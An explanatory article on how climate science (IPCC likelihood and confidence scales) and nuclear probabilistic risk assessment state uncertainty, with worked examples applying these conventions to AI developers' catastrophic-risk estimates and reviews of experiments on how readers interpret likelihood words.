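# Stating uncertainty in catastrophic risk estimates: conventions from climate science and nuclear risk assessment, and their use for AI

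## What does a risk estimate have to say about its uncertainty?

A catastrophic risk estimate is a number for the likelihood of a very harmful event, such as a reactor core melting, an ice sheet collapsing, or an AI system helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. These events have rarely or never happened, so analysts can't calculate the number from past cases alone. They build it from models, partial data and expert judgment, and the result can easily be off by a factor of ten. They therefore usually state how sure they are, most often by giving a range around a central figure.

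Climate science and nuclear engineering have written rules for stating the uncertainty in a risk estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for degrees of certainty. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they break an accident into sequences of events, give each a probability or frequency, and combine them into an overall risk, with percentiles to show the uncertainty. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, and they find no consensus on which methods qualify.

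### Two developers, one distribution

Two AI developers can hold exactly the same view of a risk and summarise it with different numbers. Suppose each estimates the probability that its newest system contributes to a catastrophe of a stated size within a year of release. Developer A reports a median risk of 0.1%, with an interval of 0.01% to 1%. Developer B holds the same view but reports a mean risk of 0.5%, with an interval of 0.005% to 1.9%. A regulator who reads both reports will probably conclude, wrongly, that B's system is five times as dangerous. The regulator may also wrongly conclude that B knows less about its system, because B's interval spans a factor of nearly 400 and A's a factor of 100.

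That shared view is a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 100% over all the values the risk might have. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of that probability lies. The 50th percentile is the median, so each developer thinks the true risk is as likely to be above 0.1% as below it. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. A credible interval is a range that someone thinks has a stated probability of containing the true value. Developer A gives an 80% credible interval, and Developer B gives a 90% one.

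| Point on the shared distribution | Risk | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.005% | B, as lower end |
| 10th percentile | 0.01% | A, as lower end |
| 50th percentile (median) | 0.1% | A, as central value |
| Mean (near the 82nd percentile) | 0.5% | B, as central value |
| 90th percentile | 1% | A, as upper end |
| 95th percentile | 1.9% | B, as upper end |

The distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. This suits an estimate that might be ten times too high or ten times too low, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios. (The distribution has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to risks above 100%, but here that probability is less than one in ten thousand.) A lognormal distribution is defined by its median and by σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, which measures the spread. Here σ is about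 1.80. On a bell curve the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, and 1.28 × 1.80 is 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, so A's interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. B's wider interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, a factor of about 19 each way.

### Why the mean and the median part

The mean and median are equal in a symmetrical distribution, but in a lognormal one the mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2), which grows quickly with the spread, σ. The mean is 1.13 times the median when σ is 0.5, 1.65 times when it is 1, five times when it is 1.8, and about 23 times when it is 2.5.

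Someone who works with well-measured equipment may never notice the gap between the mean and the median. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses a frequency with a median of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 7.8 × 10⁻⁵. It says the true frequency could easily lie above or below the median, and is very confident that it lies below the 95th percentile. If that distribution is lognormal, its mean is only about 5% above its median, so it hardly matters which one an analyst reports, whereas the choice matters a great deal for the two AI developers.

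The gap comes from the upper tail. The highest tenth of the developers' distribution, everything above 1%, contributes about 70% of the mean, while the lower half contributes less than 4%. If B's analysts dropped values above the 95th percentile as too far-fetched, the mean would fall from 0.5% to about 0.23%, but the median only from 0.1% to 0.09%. How analysts treat the values they know least about therefore strongly affects a reported mean but barely shows in a reported median.

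The choice of axis can also hide or exaggerate the tail. The NRC instructors plot the uncertainty about core damage at the Surry nuclear plant twice, on a logarithmic axis from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻³ per year and on an ordinary axis from zero to 10⁻⁴. On the ordinary axis, everything below 10⁻⁶ falls in the first hundredth of the length. The curve that A and B share would peak at about 0.004% on an ordinary axis, below the bottom of both their intervals, which is a good reason not to report the peak as the estimate.

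Fields differ on which central value to report. The NRC prefers, in most cases, a probability distribution around a mean, according to its glossary of risk terms. Physicists at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, suggest the median with the bounds of a symmetric credible interval, and acknowledge that any single number could miss key information. Either the mean or the median is acceptable if the reader knows which one it is.

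### Credible and confidence intervals

A credible interval looks just like a confidence interval, and people often confuse the two. The 90% in a 90% confidence interval is how often the method used to calculate it would produce a range containing the true value if someone repeated the data collection many times. A 90% credible interval is a range that a person believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and whatever else that person knows.

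Course material from the NRC has an example in which a component fails to start once in 75 attempts. From that record alone, the standard exact method gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 0.07% to 6.2% for the probability of failure. The instructors instead start with a distribution for the whole industry, which has a mean of 0.5% and a 90% interval of 0.023% to 1.5%. Updating it with the plant's own record gives a mean of 0.74% and a 90% credible interval of 0.13% to 1.8%. This interval is much narrower because it also uses data from other plants, so the narrowing is justified only if those plants are comparable.

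Data alone provide very little information about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If five comparable AI systems each ran for a year without one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual risk would be about 45%. Any developer who reports an upper end of 1% or 2% has therefore relied on models and judgment, and the interval is a credible interval whatever the developer calls it.

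The word "confidence" causes confusion because nuclear risk assessment and climate science use it differently. The NRC glossary quotes a definition of an uncertainty range as one in which a result should lie "within a specified level of confidence", and gives the 5th to 95th percentiles as the usual choice. This is a credible interval. For the IPCC, confidence is a qualitative grade for how well evidence and agreement support a finding. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns against reading this grade as a probability or as statistical confidence. An old disagreement about whether probability is a degree of belief or a long-run frequency underlies the confusion. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (SRA, 2020) holds that nobody can meaningfully define a probability without referring to these different types.

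Risk analysts also separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in outcomes that the model treats as chance, such as which year an accident happens. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the true accident frequency. The NRC instructors illustrate both with a relief valve. Uncertainty about how many times it will operate before it fails is aleatory, and uncertainty about its true failure rate is epistemic.

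The intervals of A and B are epistemic. Each possible value of the risk already allows for chance, and the range shows how unsure the developers are about which value is right. To get a single probability for the catastrophe, one has to average over that range. The instructors illustrate this with a coin that may be biased. The overall probability of a result is the average of its probabilities under each possible bias, weighted by how credible each bias is. Likewise, A and B should both put the overall probability of their catastrophe at the mean, 0.5%, even though both think it 82% likely that the true risk is lower.

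### Why climate science and nuclear engineering

The IPCC and nuclear engineers are worth copying because they have had to report on rare, severe outcomes with little data and a good deal of expert judgment, especially in some of their work. Much of what the IPCC assesses rests on plentiful measurement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to report on the tails of distributions, since an unlikely outcome can matter greatly if it is large, persistent, widespread or irreversible. They let authors base a probability on statistics, models or expert views, and in every case ask for a written account of the evidence and reasoning.

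Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller events that people can observe. Jackson and colleagues trace this method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to use it. Even the smaller events can be rare. The industry-wide figures that the NRC instructors cite include 3 failures in 713 trials of explosive valves, and 2 failures in more than 16 million running hours of service water pumps.

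Researchers disagree about whether PRA itself can be applied to AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite researchers who have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, but also say the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, are more doubtful. Classical PRA assumes analysts can list the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended environment may fail in ways nobody listed. The catastrophes in question also haven't occurred, so nobody can check the models against outcomes the way insurers check flood models against flood records.

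These objections to the models are serious, but they are much weaker as objections to the reporting conventions, because a 95th percentile means the same thing whether it comes from a fault tree or from the judgment of a dozen people. False precision is still a concern for the conventions. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants were sceptical of highly detailed models built on sparse evidence, which may look more accurate than they are. A pair of percentiles can mislead in the same way.

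### What a reader must know before comparing two intervals

A and B were easy to reconcile because they differed in almost nothing except their central value and width. Teams producing real estimates may have differed on any of the following.

- The quantity. A probability per year is a different thing from a probability per system or by a given date, and some AI risk models produce annual expected damages instead. Scope can differ even under one label. The NRC found that some analysts counted fires and floods inside a plant as "internal events", that others left them out, and that some used the term without defining it.

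- The central value. It may be a mean, a median or the most likely value, and for A and B the choice between mean and median alone makes a fivefold difference.

- The width. An interval without a stated percentage is close to useless, since the same belief can yield a narrow range or a wide one.

- The sources of uncertainty. The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's parameters, about the model's form, and about what the model leaves out. Many intervals include only the parameters. Correlations matter as well. Suppose an accident requires two identical pumps to fail, and the failure probability of such a pump is either 1% or 3%, with equal credence. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.04%, but the pumps share whichever value is true, so the right answer is 0.05%. The NRC glossary warns that ignoring this link makes both the mean and the uncertainty too small.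 According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models simply assume that their parameters are independent.

- The method of combining experts. If one expert puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, their arithmetic average is 0.505% and their geometric average is 0.1%.

- How the analysts obtained the judgments. It matters who the experts were, what evidence they had, and whether they answered before or after talking to one another. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member of a team write down an assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, which can leave the range too narrow. In AI risk modelling the "experts" may not even be people, since some researchers have experimented with language models in that role.

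## How does the IPCC state likelihood and confidence?

Developers A and B each gave a central value and a range, but neither said how good the evidence behind them was. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance note, authors must first grade the evidence and the agreement among experts, then combine the two into a level of confidence. They state a probability only if the evidence allows one. The same rules apply to all three IPCC working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it.

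### Grading evidence and agreement

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The evidence can include theory, observations, models and expert judgment. It is usually most robust when several independent lines of high-quality evidence support the same conclusion.

Next, authors grade agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement means the level of consensus in the scientific community, so a chapter's authors can be unanimous about a finding even when agreement on it is low. Agreement also differs from consistency among studies, because a few weak studies may all give the same answer without persuading the field.

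Authors use the grades for evidence and agreement to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Better evidence and wider agreement generally bring higher confidence, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels from the same grades. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors should state a confidence level or a probability. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only the two grades. For combinations in between, they assign a confidence level where they can.

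Low confidence means that a finding is the best available conclusion from weak or disputed evidence. It is easy to misread as meaning that the authors think the finding is false, or that they have high confidence in its opposite. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to report low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they included them.

Most of these forms appear in the opening chapter of the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report (2021). In *Framing, Context and Methods*, Chen, Rojas and colleagues judge that past projections of warming broadly match later observations, and rate this finding only by its evidence and agreement ("limited evidence, high agreement"). They have high confidence that the emissions pledges countries had made by 2020 were too small to keep warming well below 2°C. They also estimate that the world warmed by about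 0.1°C between roughly 1750 and the late nineteenth century, with a likely range of –0.1°C to +0.3°C and medium confidence. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, as the IPCC did in 2007 when it called the warming of the climate system unequivocal.

### The likelihood scale

Authors who have enough evidence for a probability can express it with a word from the likelihood scale.

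| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (additional term) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (additional term) | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (additional term) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

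The ranges overlap. An outcome with a probability of 99.5% is virtually certain, but it is also very likely and likely. "Likely" therefore sets a floor of 66% and no ceiling. A reader may guess that a team which wrote "likely" couldn't defend 90%, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so nothing much should depend on whether a probability is 65% or 67%. (Many readers take the words to mean something less extreme than the table does, which is a separate problem.)

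The scale is too coarse for rare catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers 0 to 1%, which includes both Developer A's whole interval, 0.01% to 1%, and a risk of one in a million. A regulator would learn very little from the words alone. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a numerical range when authors have enough information to give one.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because the phrase means that the probability lies between 33% and 66%. If a team has no idea whether rainfall in some region will increase or decrease, it has no evidence for that range. The team should report its grades for evidence and agreement instead.

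### From a poorly understood variable to a full distribution

The guidance note gives six criteria, lettered A to F, for deciding how much authors should report based on what they know about a quantity.

| Criterion | What the authors can establish | What they should report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Very little: the variable is ambiguous, poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only, with no level of confidence; the factors that govern the variable |
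| B | The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement; why they don't expect the opposite change |
| C | An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement; the assumptions, and confidence in any that strongly affect the result |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence alone; what determines the outer bounds |
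| E | A probability for an event or a range of outcomes | The likelihood, normally with high or very high confidence; the probability of other outcomes, including the tails, where useful |
| F | A full probability distribution, or several | A graph or a set of percentiles, normally with high or very high confidence; the method, and numbers for the tails where possible |

From D onwards, authors should also estimate the role of structural uncertainty, the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from a model's form or what it leaves out. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this uncertainty.

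Developers A and B published percentiles, as IPCC authors would under criterion F. An IPCC team would have trouble justifying that for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the team would need high confidence in the models behind the distribution. Criterion C or D would probably fit better. The team might then report that the risk is on the order of one in a thousand, list its assumptions, and give a level of confidence. IPCC authors sometimes make an exception and publish a probability with only medium confidence, but they then have to state that confidence level.

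Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no way of marking deep uncertainty, even with the six criteria. Climate researchers use this term for situations where experts can't agree on which model to use or which probability distribution describes their uncertainty.

When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest grading the certainty of the cause and the effect separately. For example, a team may be very sure what a two-metre rise in sea level would do to a port, but quite unsure whether the sea will rise that far. With a single grade, readers couldn't tell which part was in doubt. Separate grades are especially useful for severe outcomes with uncertain causes.

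### Reaching a judgment and documenting it

The IPCC explains the basis for each key finding in what it calls a traceable account. This may cover the standards of evidence the authors applied, how they reconciled different lines of evidence, and what they assumed. In the Sixth Assessment Report, section numbers in curly brackets follow each paragraph of a chapter's summary, so a reader can look up the basis for a grade. However, Chen and colleagues mention critics who doubt that readers can trace the expert judgments behind some conclusions.

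Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to write down their own assessments before a discussion, and want teams to notice when members change their views during it and leave time to review those changes. They suggest formal elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, where appropriate. Wording also needs care, because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. Giving both figures can avoid this bias.

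A team that starts from the last report's range may also adjust it less than the new evidence warrants. Having members write down their judgments privately won't help much if they all have that range in mind.

### A worked example: climate sensitivity

In the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, a range in square brackets, [x to y], is a 90% credible interval unless the authors state otherwise. Chen and colleagues don't require authors to split the remaining 10% probability equally between values below x and values above y, so the two ends are not always the 5th and 95th percentiles.

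The IPCC calls a 90% interval a "very likely range" and a 66% interval a "likely range". These terms are a little more precise than those on the likelihood scale, where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. For an interval, the IPCC uses the bottom of the scale's range as the exact figure, which makes intervals much easier to compare.

The IPCC's estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity uses both likelihood and confidence. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the amount by which the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The Sixth Assessment Report gives a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. It assigns high confidence to the lower end of the very likely range and medium confidence to the upper end.

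The two ranges give a rough outline of the distribution. About 66% of the probability lies between 2.5°C and 4°C, another 24% lies in the two outer bands (2°C to 2.5°C and 4°C to 5°C), and 10% lies outside both. The very likely range extends 1°C below the best estimate but 2°C above it, so the true value could be further above the best estimate than below it. The confidence grades indicate that the bound at 2°C has a firmer basis than the bound at 5°C, which the percentages can't show.

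Earlier authors also had more trouble with the upper end.

| Report | Likely range | Lower tail | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 2–4.5°C | Very unlikely below 1.5°C | No likelihood given for values above 4.5°C |
| Fifth (2013) | 1.5–4.5°C, high confidence | Extremely unlikely below 1°C, high confidence | Very unlikely above 6°C, medium confidence |
| Sixth (2021) | 2.5–4°C, high confidence | Very likely range starts at 2°C, high confidence | Very likely range ends at 5°C, medium confidence |

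In 2007 the IPCC's authors could put a number on the lower tail but not on the upper one, so they left the upper tail open. In 2013 and 2021 they put numbers on the upper tail too, but with lower confidence than for the lower tail. A single range with a single confidence level would have hidden this difference. Treating the tails separately seems a good model for catastrophic risk, because the upper tail usually matters most and authors usually know least about it.

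The first three assessment reports, from 1990 to 2001, also gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The range may have stayed the same because new research didn't narrow it, or partly because authors anchored on the old numbers. The ranges alone don't show which.

### How the rules developed

IPCC authors have used defined terms for uncertainty since the first report in 1990, and they received common guidance in 2000 for the third report. A second guidance note followed in 2005, but the working groups still took different approaches. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the group on limiting climate change graded only evidence and agreement, the impacts group used both confidence and likelihood, and the physical-science group relied mainly on likelihood. The confidence terms were also defined numerically at that time, so authors had two numerical scales with different words.

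In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC with six recommendations on uncertainty. The council asked IPCC authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only with sufficient evidence, to explain how they reached their ratings, and to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vague outcomes. The guidance note, finished that November, addressed these points by making confidence purely qualitative and requiring authors to give a traceable account of their ratings.

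The response to two other recommendations was weaker. The Council wanted the likelihood scale stated in numbers as well as words. In response, the working group leaders promised to display the definitions more often. Chen and colleagues later rejected printing a number beside every term as impractical. The Council also recommended formal expert elicitation for key results where practical, but the note only encourages it.

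The IPCC kept the 2010 rules for the sixth cycle. By then, critics had complained that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales were unclear (Janzwood, *Confident, likely, or both*).

There was no sign of a revised note for the seventh cycle by early October 2026. The organisers of a February workshop still cited the 2010 note in *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), which the IPCC had neither reviewed nor endorsed. At the same workshop, an IPCC vice-chair, Ürge-Vorsatz (2026), described confidence statements in the same terms of evidence and agreement in *Introduction to IPCC processes*. A revision is still possible, since the workshop aimed in part to recommend ways of strengthening uncertainty assessments. But it would come late for the physical-science volume, whose first full draft the IPCC (2026) scheduled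 for expert review from 10 August to 2 October.

### Should a likelihood always carry a confidence grade?

When IPCC authors write "very likely" without stating a confidence level, readers are supposed to assume high or very high confidence. Researchers disagree about whether authors should state both likelihood and confidence.

Mach and colleagues, who studied expert judgment in the Fifth Assessment Report, recommended in 2017 that authors preferably present the likelihood alone. This would be simpler to read. It would also suit analysts who use IPCC findings in their own models, because they can enter a probability but have no standard way to enter "medium confidence".

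The argument for stating both likelihood and confidence is that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The likely range for climate sensitivity was the same in 2013 as in 1990, but researchers had done much more work by then. Without a confidence grade, the two findings would look identical. A government choosing between two policies justified by equal probabilities might sensibly prefer the one with better evidence.

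Using both measures can produce an apparent contradiction. In 2013 the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. "Likely" leaves a probability of at most about a third for all values outside that range, so the IPCC apparently also had high confidence that the probability of a value above 6°C was no more than about a third. But it had only medium confidence in its finding that values above 6°C were very unlikely, which leaves it unclear whether the evidence about those values deserves high or medium confidence.

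Under a 2018 proposal in the journal *Climatic Change*, the same outcome can have two confidence grades, because each grade applies to a particular probability statement rather than to the outcome itself. For example, there is very good evidence that the probability of exceeding 6°C is below a third, and fairly good evidence that it is below a tenth. Authors can therefore raise their confidence without new research by making a less precise claim.

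The proposal puts this in mathematical form by replacing the single probability distribution with a set of distributions that the authors accept as reasonable at each level of confidence. The probability of an outcome then ranges from the lowest to the highest value given by any distribution in the set. The high-confidence set contains every distribution in the medium-confidence set and others, so its probability ranges are at least as wide. Findings are consistent if the authors can fit them all into one series of nested sets.

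In the 2021 figures, the probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C is at most 10%, with medium confidence. A planner who relies only on high-confidence findings has to use the likely range, 2.5°C to 4°C, which leaves a probability of up to 34% outside it. No other high-confidence finding rules out that all of this lies above 5°C, so the planner's upper limit is 34%, more than three times the limit that the same assessment gives with medium confidence.

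The IPCC hasn't adopted the nested sets, but Chen and colleagues accept the trade-off behind them. They describe cases where a team could call a finding either "very likely" with high confidence or "likely" with very high confidence, and they let the team choose whichever statement gives readers more balanced information.

Formal sets would require more work from volunteer authors who are already short of time, and looser wording can help a divided team agree on a text. The proposal also doesn't specify how wide the high-confidence set should be, so authors would still have to use their judgment, and two teams with the same evidence could choose different widths.

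## Do readers and authors use the IPCC's terms as defined?

The likelihood scale works only if readers give its words roughly the probabilities in the table. Most readers don't, even with the table in front of them. They take "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word helps, but in the largest experiment about 60% of estimates still fell outside the range.

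### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors would accept. One group saw no definitions of the likelihood words. A second group could click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside every likelihood word, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one within it.

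| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The table helped little, as 52% of people who could open it gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%, compared with 51% of those who had no table. Interpretations also varied widely, with a quarter of participants taking "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, 64% put at least two of the terms in the wrong order, compared with 50% of those who saw numbers.

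Some of the sentences were awkward, which might have made the results look worse. One called it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent, and a reader who missed the "not" would have given a high probability. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, so awkward wording probably explains only a small part of the misreading.

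The Illinois participants also came from a university town, so they may not have been typical readers. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, surveyed Americans nationally and found the same tendency to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them. Unlike in the Illinois experiment, people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, but the benefit of adding numbers didn't depend on either.

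The multi-country study followed in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that it covered 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing the same four terms. One condition followed the IPCC's existing practice, with the terms in the text and their ranges in a separate table. In the other, each term appeared with its range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The researchers counted how many of the participants' best estimates fell within the IPCC's range.

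| Term | Word in the sentence, table supplied | Word and range together |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

On average the share rose from about 27% to about 40%. Readers with the table (first column) did only slightly better than random guessing. Someone who picked numbers at random between 0 and 100% would land in the range for "unlikely" 33% of the time and in the range for "very unlikely" 10% of the time.

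However, counting hits and misses treats a small error the same as a large one. Judging by the Illinois medians, many readers of "likely" and "unlikely" choose probabilities close to the boundary, and an estimate of 86% for "very likely" does little harm. But the median for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the highest probability the term allows. The mean can be higher still. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) put the public's mean reading at 41%. The scale therefore seems to fail worst at low probabilities, where analysts would need it for catastrophes.

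Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the British interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while the Chinese interpretations differed much more and varied more from reader to reader. Numbers also help here. In the 2014 study, readers in different languages interpreted the terms more similarly when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

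### Would different definitions work better?

The IPCC's ranges may be a poor match for how people ordinarily use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used answers from more than 300 Americans in the multi-country survey to find the range of probabilities that best matched ordinary use of each word. One of their two methods gave 0–15% for "very unlikely", 15–40% for "unlikely", 40–75% for "likely" and 75–100% for "very likely". They then checked these ranges against the answers of British and Australian participants. Between 40% and 50% of the estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's, even though the participants had seen the IPCC's table and not the new one.

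This is an improvement, but about half of the readings still fell outside the intended ranges. Part of the gain comes from widening the extreme categories, which makes readings more likely to fall inside them. The new scale would also let authors call an outcome "likely" even if they gave it a 45% chance, which makes it less likely than not. No set of ranges can suit everyone when people disagree this much about what the words mean.

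Institutions also define the same terms differently, so readers need to check the definitions in each document. Ho and colleagues compared the vocabularies of two intelligence bodies, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. The US council would call an event with a 30% chance "unlikely", a term it used for 20–45%. Defence Intelligence would call the same event a "realistic possibility", because it used "unlikely" only for 15–20%. The IPCC would call it "unlikely", as the US council would, but its range for the term starts at zero.

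### How authors apply the scheme

IPCC authors know the definitions, but some still find the scales confusing. A 2020 analysis in *Climatic Change* counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and frozen regions, and drew on 14 interviews with IPCC authors and Bureau members. The use of confidence terms had increased greatly over earlier reports, and it kept increasing in these three. Interviewees described lasting confusion about how to interpret the evidence and agreement grades, the confidence scale and the likelihood scale. They came from only four chapters and the Bureau, and included only people who answered the request, so the interviews are better evidence that the confusion exists than of how common it is.

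Confidence grades may also be hard to reproduce. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint that proposes an updated framework, authors often base confidence statements on expert judgment rather than a transparent process that others could repeat.

Authors can also follow the rules and still leave it unclear which claims they graded. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives an example from the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts. In one sentence, the report says that the warming levels that would trigger tipping points remain uncertain and that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. The sentence ends with "medium confidence", which could apply to both claims or only to the second.

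When authors use likelihood words, they mostly describe what they expect to happen. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely" in the Sixth Assessment Report. This is partly a choice of phrasing, since a low probability of more than 2°C of warming can also be described as a high probability of less. But readers looking for unlikely, severe outcomes will probably find few labelled as such. Word counts also can't show whether an author who wrote "likely" meant a probability above 66%.

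Authors' caution adds to readers' errors. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) argue that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative. If an author writes "likely" where "very likely" could have been justified, and a reader then takes "likely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than the IPCC's definition, both the author's caution and the reader's error weaken the finding.

### Words attached to severe outcomes

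Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how large the consequences are. Budescu and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Patt and Schrag, which showed that writers and readers interpret probability words differently, and that the severity of the consequences affects the interpretation.

Patt and Schrag suspected that the public might underestimate the IPCC's probabilities for severe outcomes, because people ordinarily use stronger words for the same probability when the outcome is worse. A friend who calls a 10% chance of drizzle "unlikely" may well call a 10% chance of a hurricane "a real possibility". Listeners get used to this and discount strong words about terrible events. IPCC authors are supposed to use the same word for the same probability whatever the outcome, so a reader who applies the usual discount will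 infer too low a probability.

The Illinois data offer weak evidence of such a shift. Participants gave "likely" significantly higher values in a sentence about extreme hot and cold temperatures than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues attributed this mainly to the phrase "most extreme" being vaguer than a height in metres, but acknowledged that severity or other differences between the events could also have contributed.

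Another problem with "unlikely", newer experiments suggest, is that it leads readers to think of reasons why an event won't happen. In late 2025, Juanchich and colleagues published eight experiments with 4,150 participants that compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility". In the first experiment, 301 UK residents read forecasts of climate events. They gave the two phrases similar probabilities, about 19% for "unlikely" and about 15% for "a small possibility". Yet when they had to complete a sentence about a flood with a reason, 91% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen, compared with 21% of the "small possibility" group. In the "unlikely" group, 53% also thought that a scientist who used the word was disagreeing with colleagues.

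In the second experiment, 481 people looked at a graph of how many climate models had produced each amount of sea-level rise, and picked an amount to complete a forecast. When the forecast used "unlikely", 60% picked an amount that no model had produced, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". Most participants understood the graph. They seem to use "unlikely" for things outside the evidence, so an analyst who calls a meltdown "unlikely" may sound as if the analysis had ruled it out.

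The wording may also affect decisions. Juanchich (2020) proposed replacing "very unlikely" with "a very small probability", and changing the other low terms in the same way. In a role-playing experiment, people who read the positive phrases were less likely to omit a necessary precaution. Newer results are mixed. When 802 people read forecasts that warming might reach 3°C, the wording made no measurable difference to how concerned they were. The participants in the experiments described here were UK residents reading short forecasts, and officials with a full report and a budget to allocate may respond differently.

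A reader can therefore overestimate the probability of a catastrophe and still give the risk too little attention. A planner who thinks "very unlikely" means 33%, but treats the event as something that won't happen, is wrong about both the size of the risk and what to do about it. The 2009 and 2014 experiments also did not cover the probabilities that matter most. They tested no term below "very unlikely", so they didn't measure how people read "exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's term for 0–1%.

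### Words, numbers or both?

Numbers without words do well in the experiments. In the study of 3°C warming, both "10–33%" and "a small probability" directed people's attention to the possibility that the outcome would happen, and people inferred more scientific agreement from either than from "unlikely".

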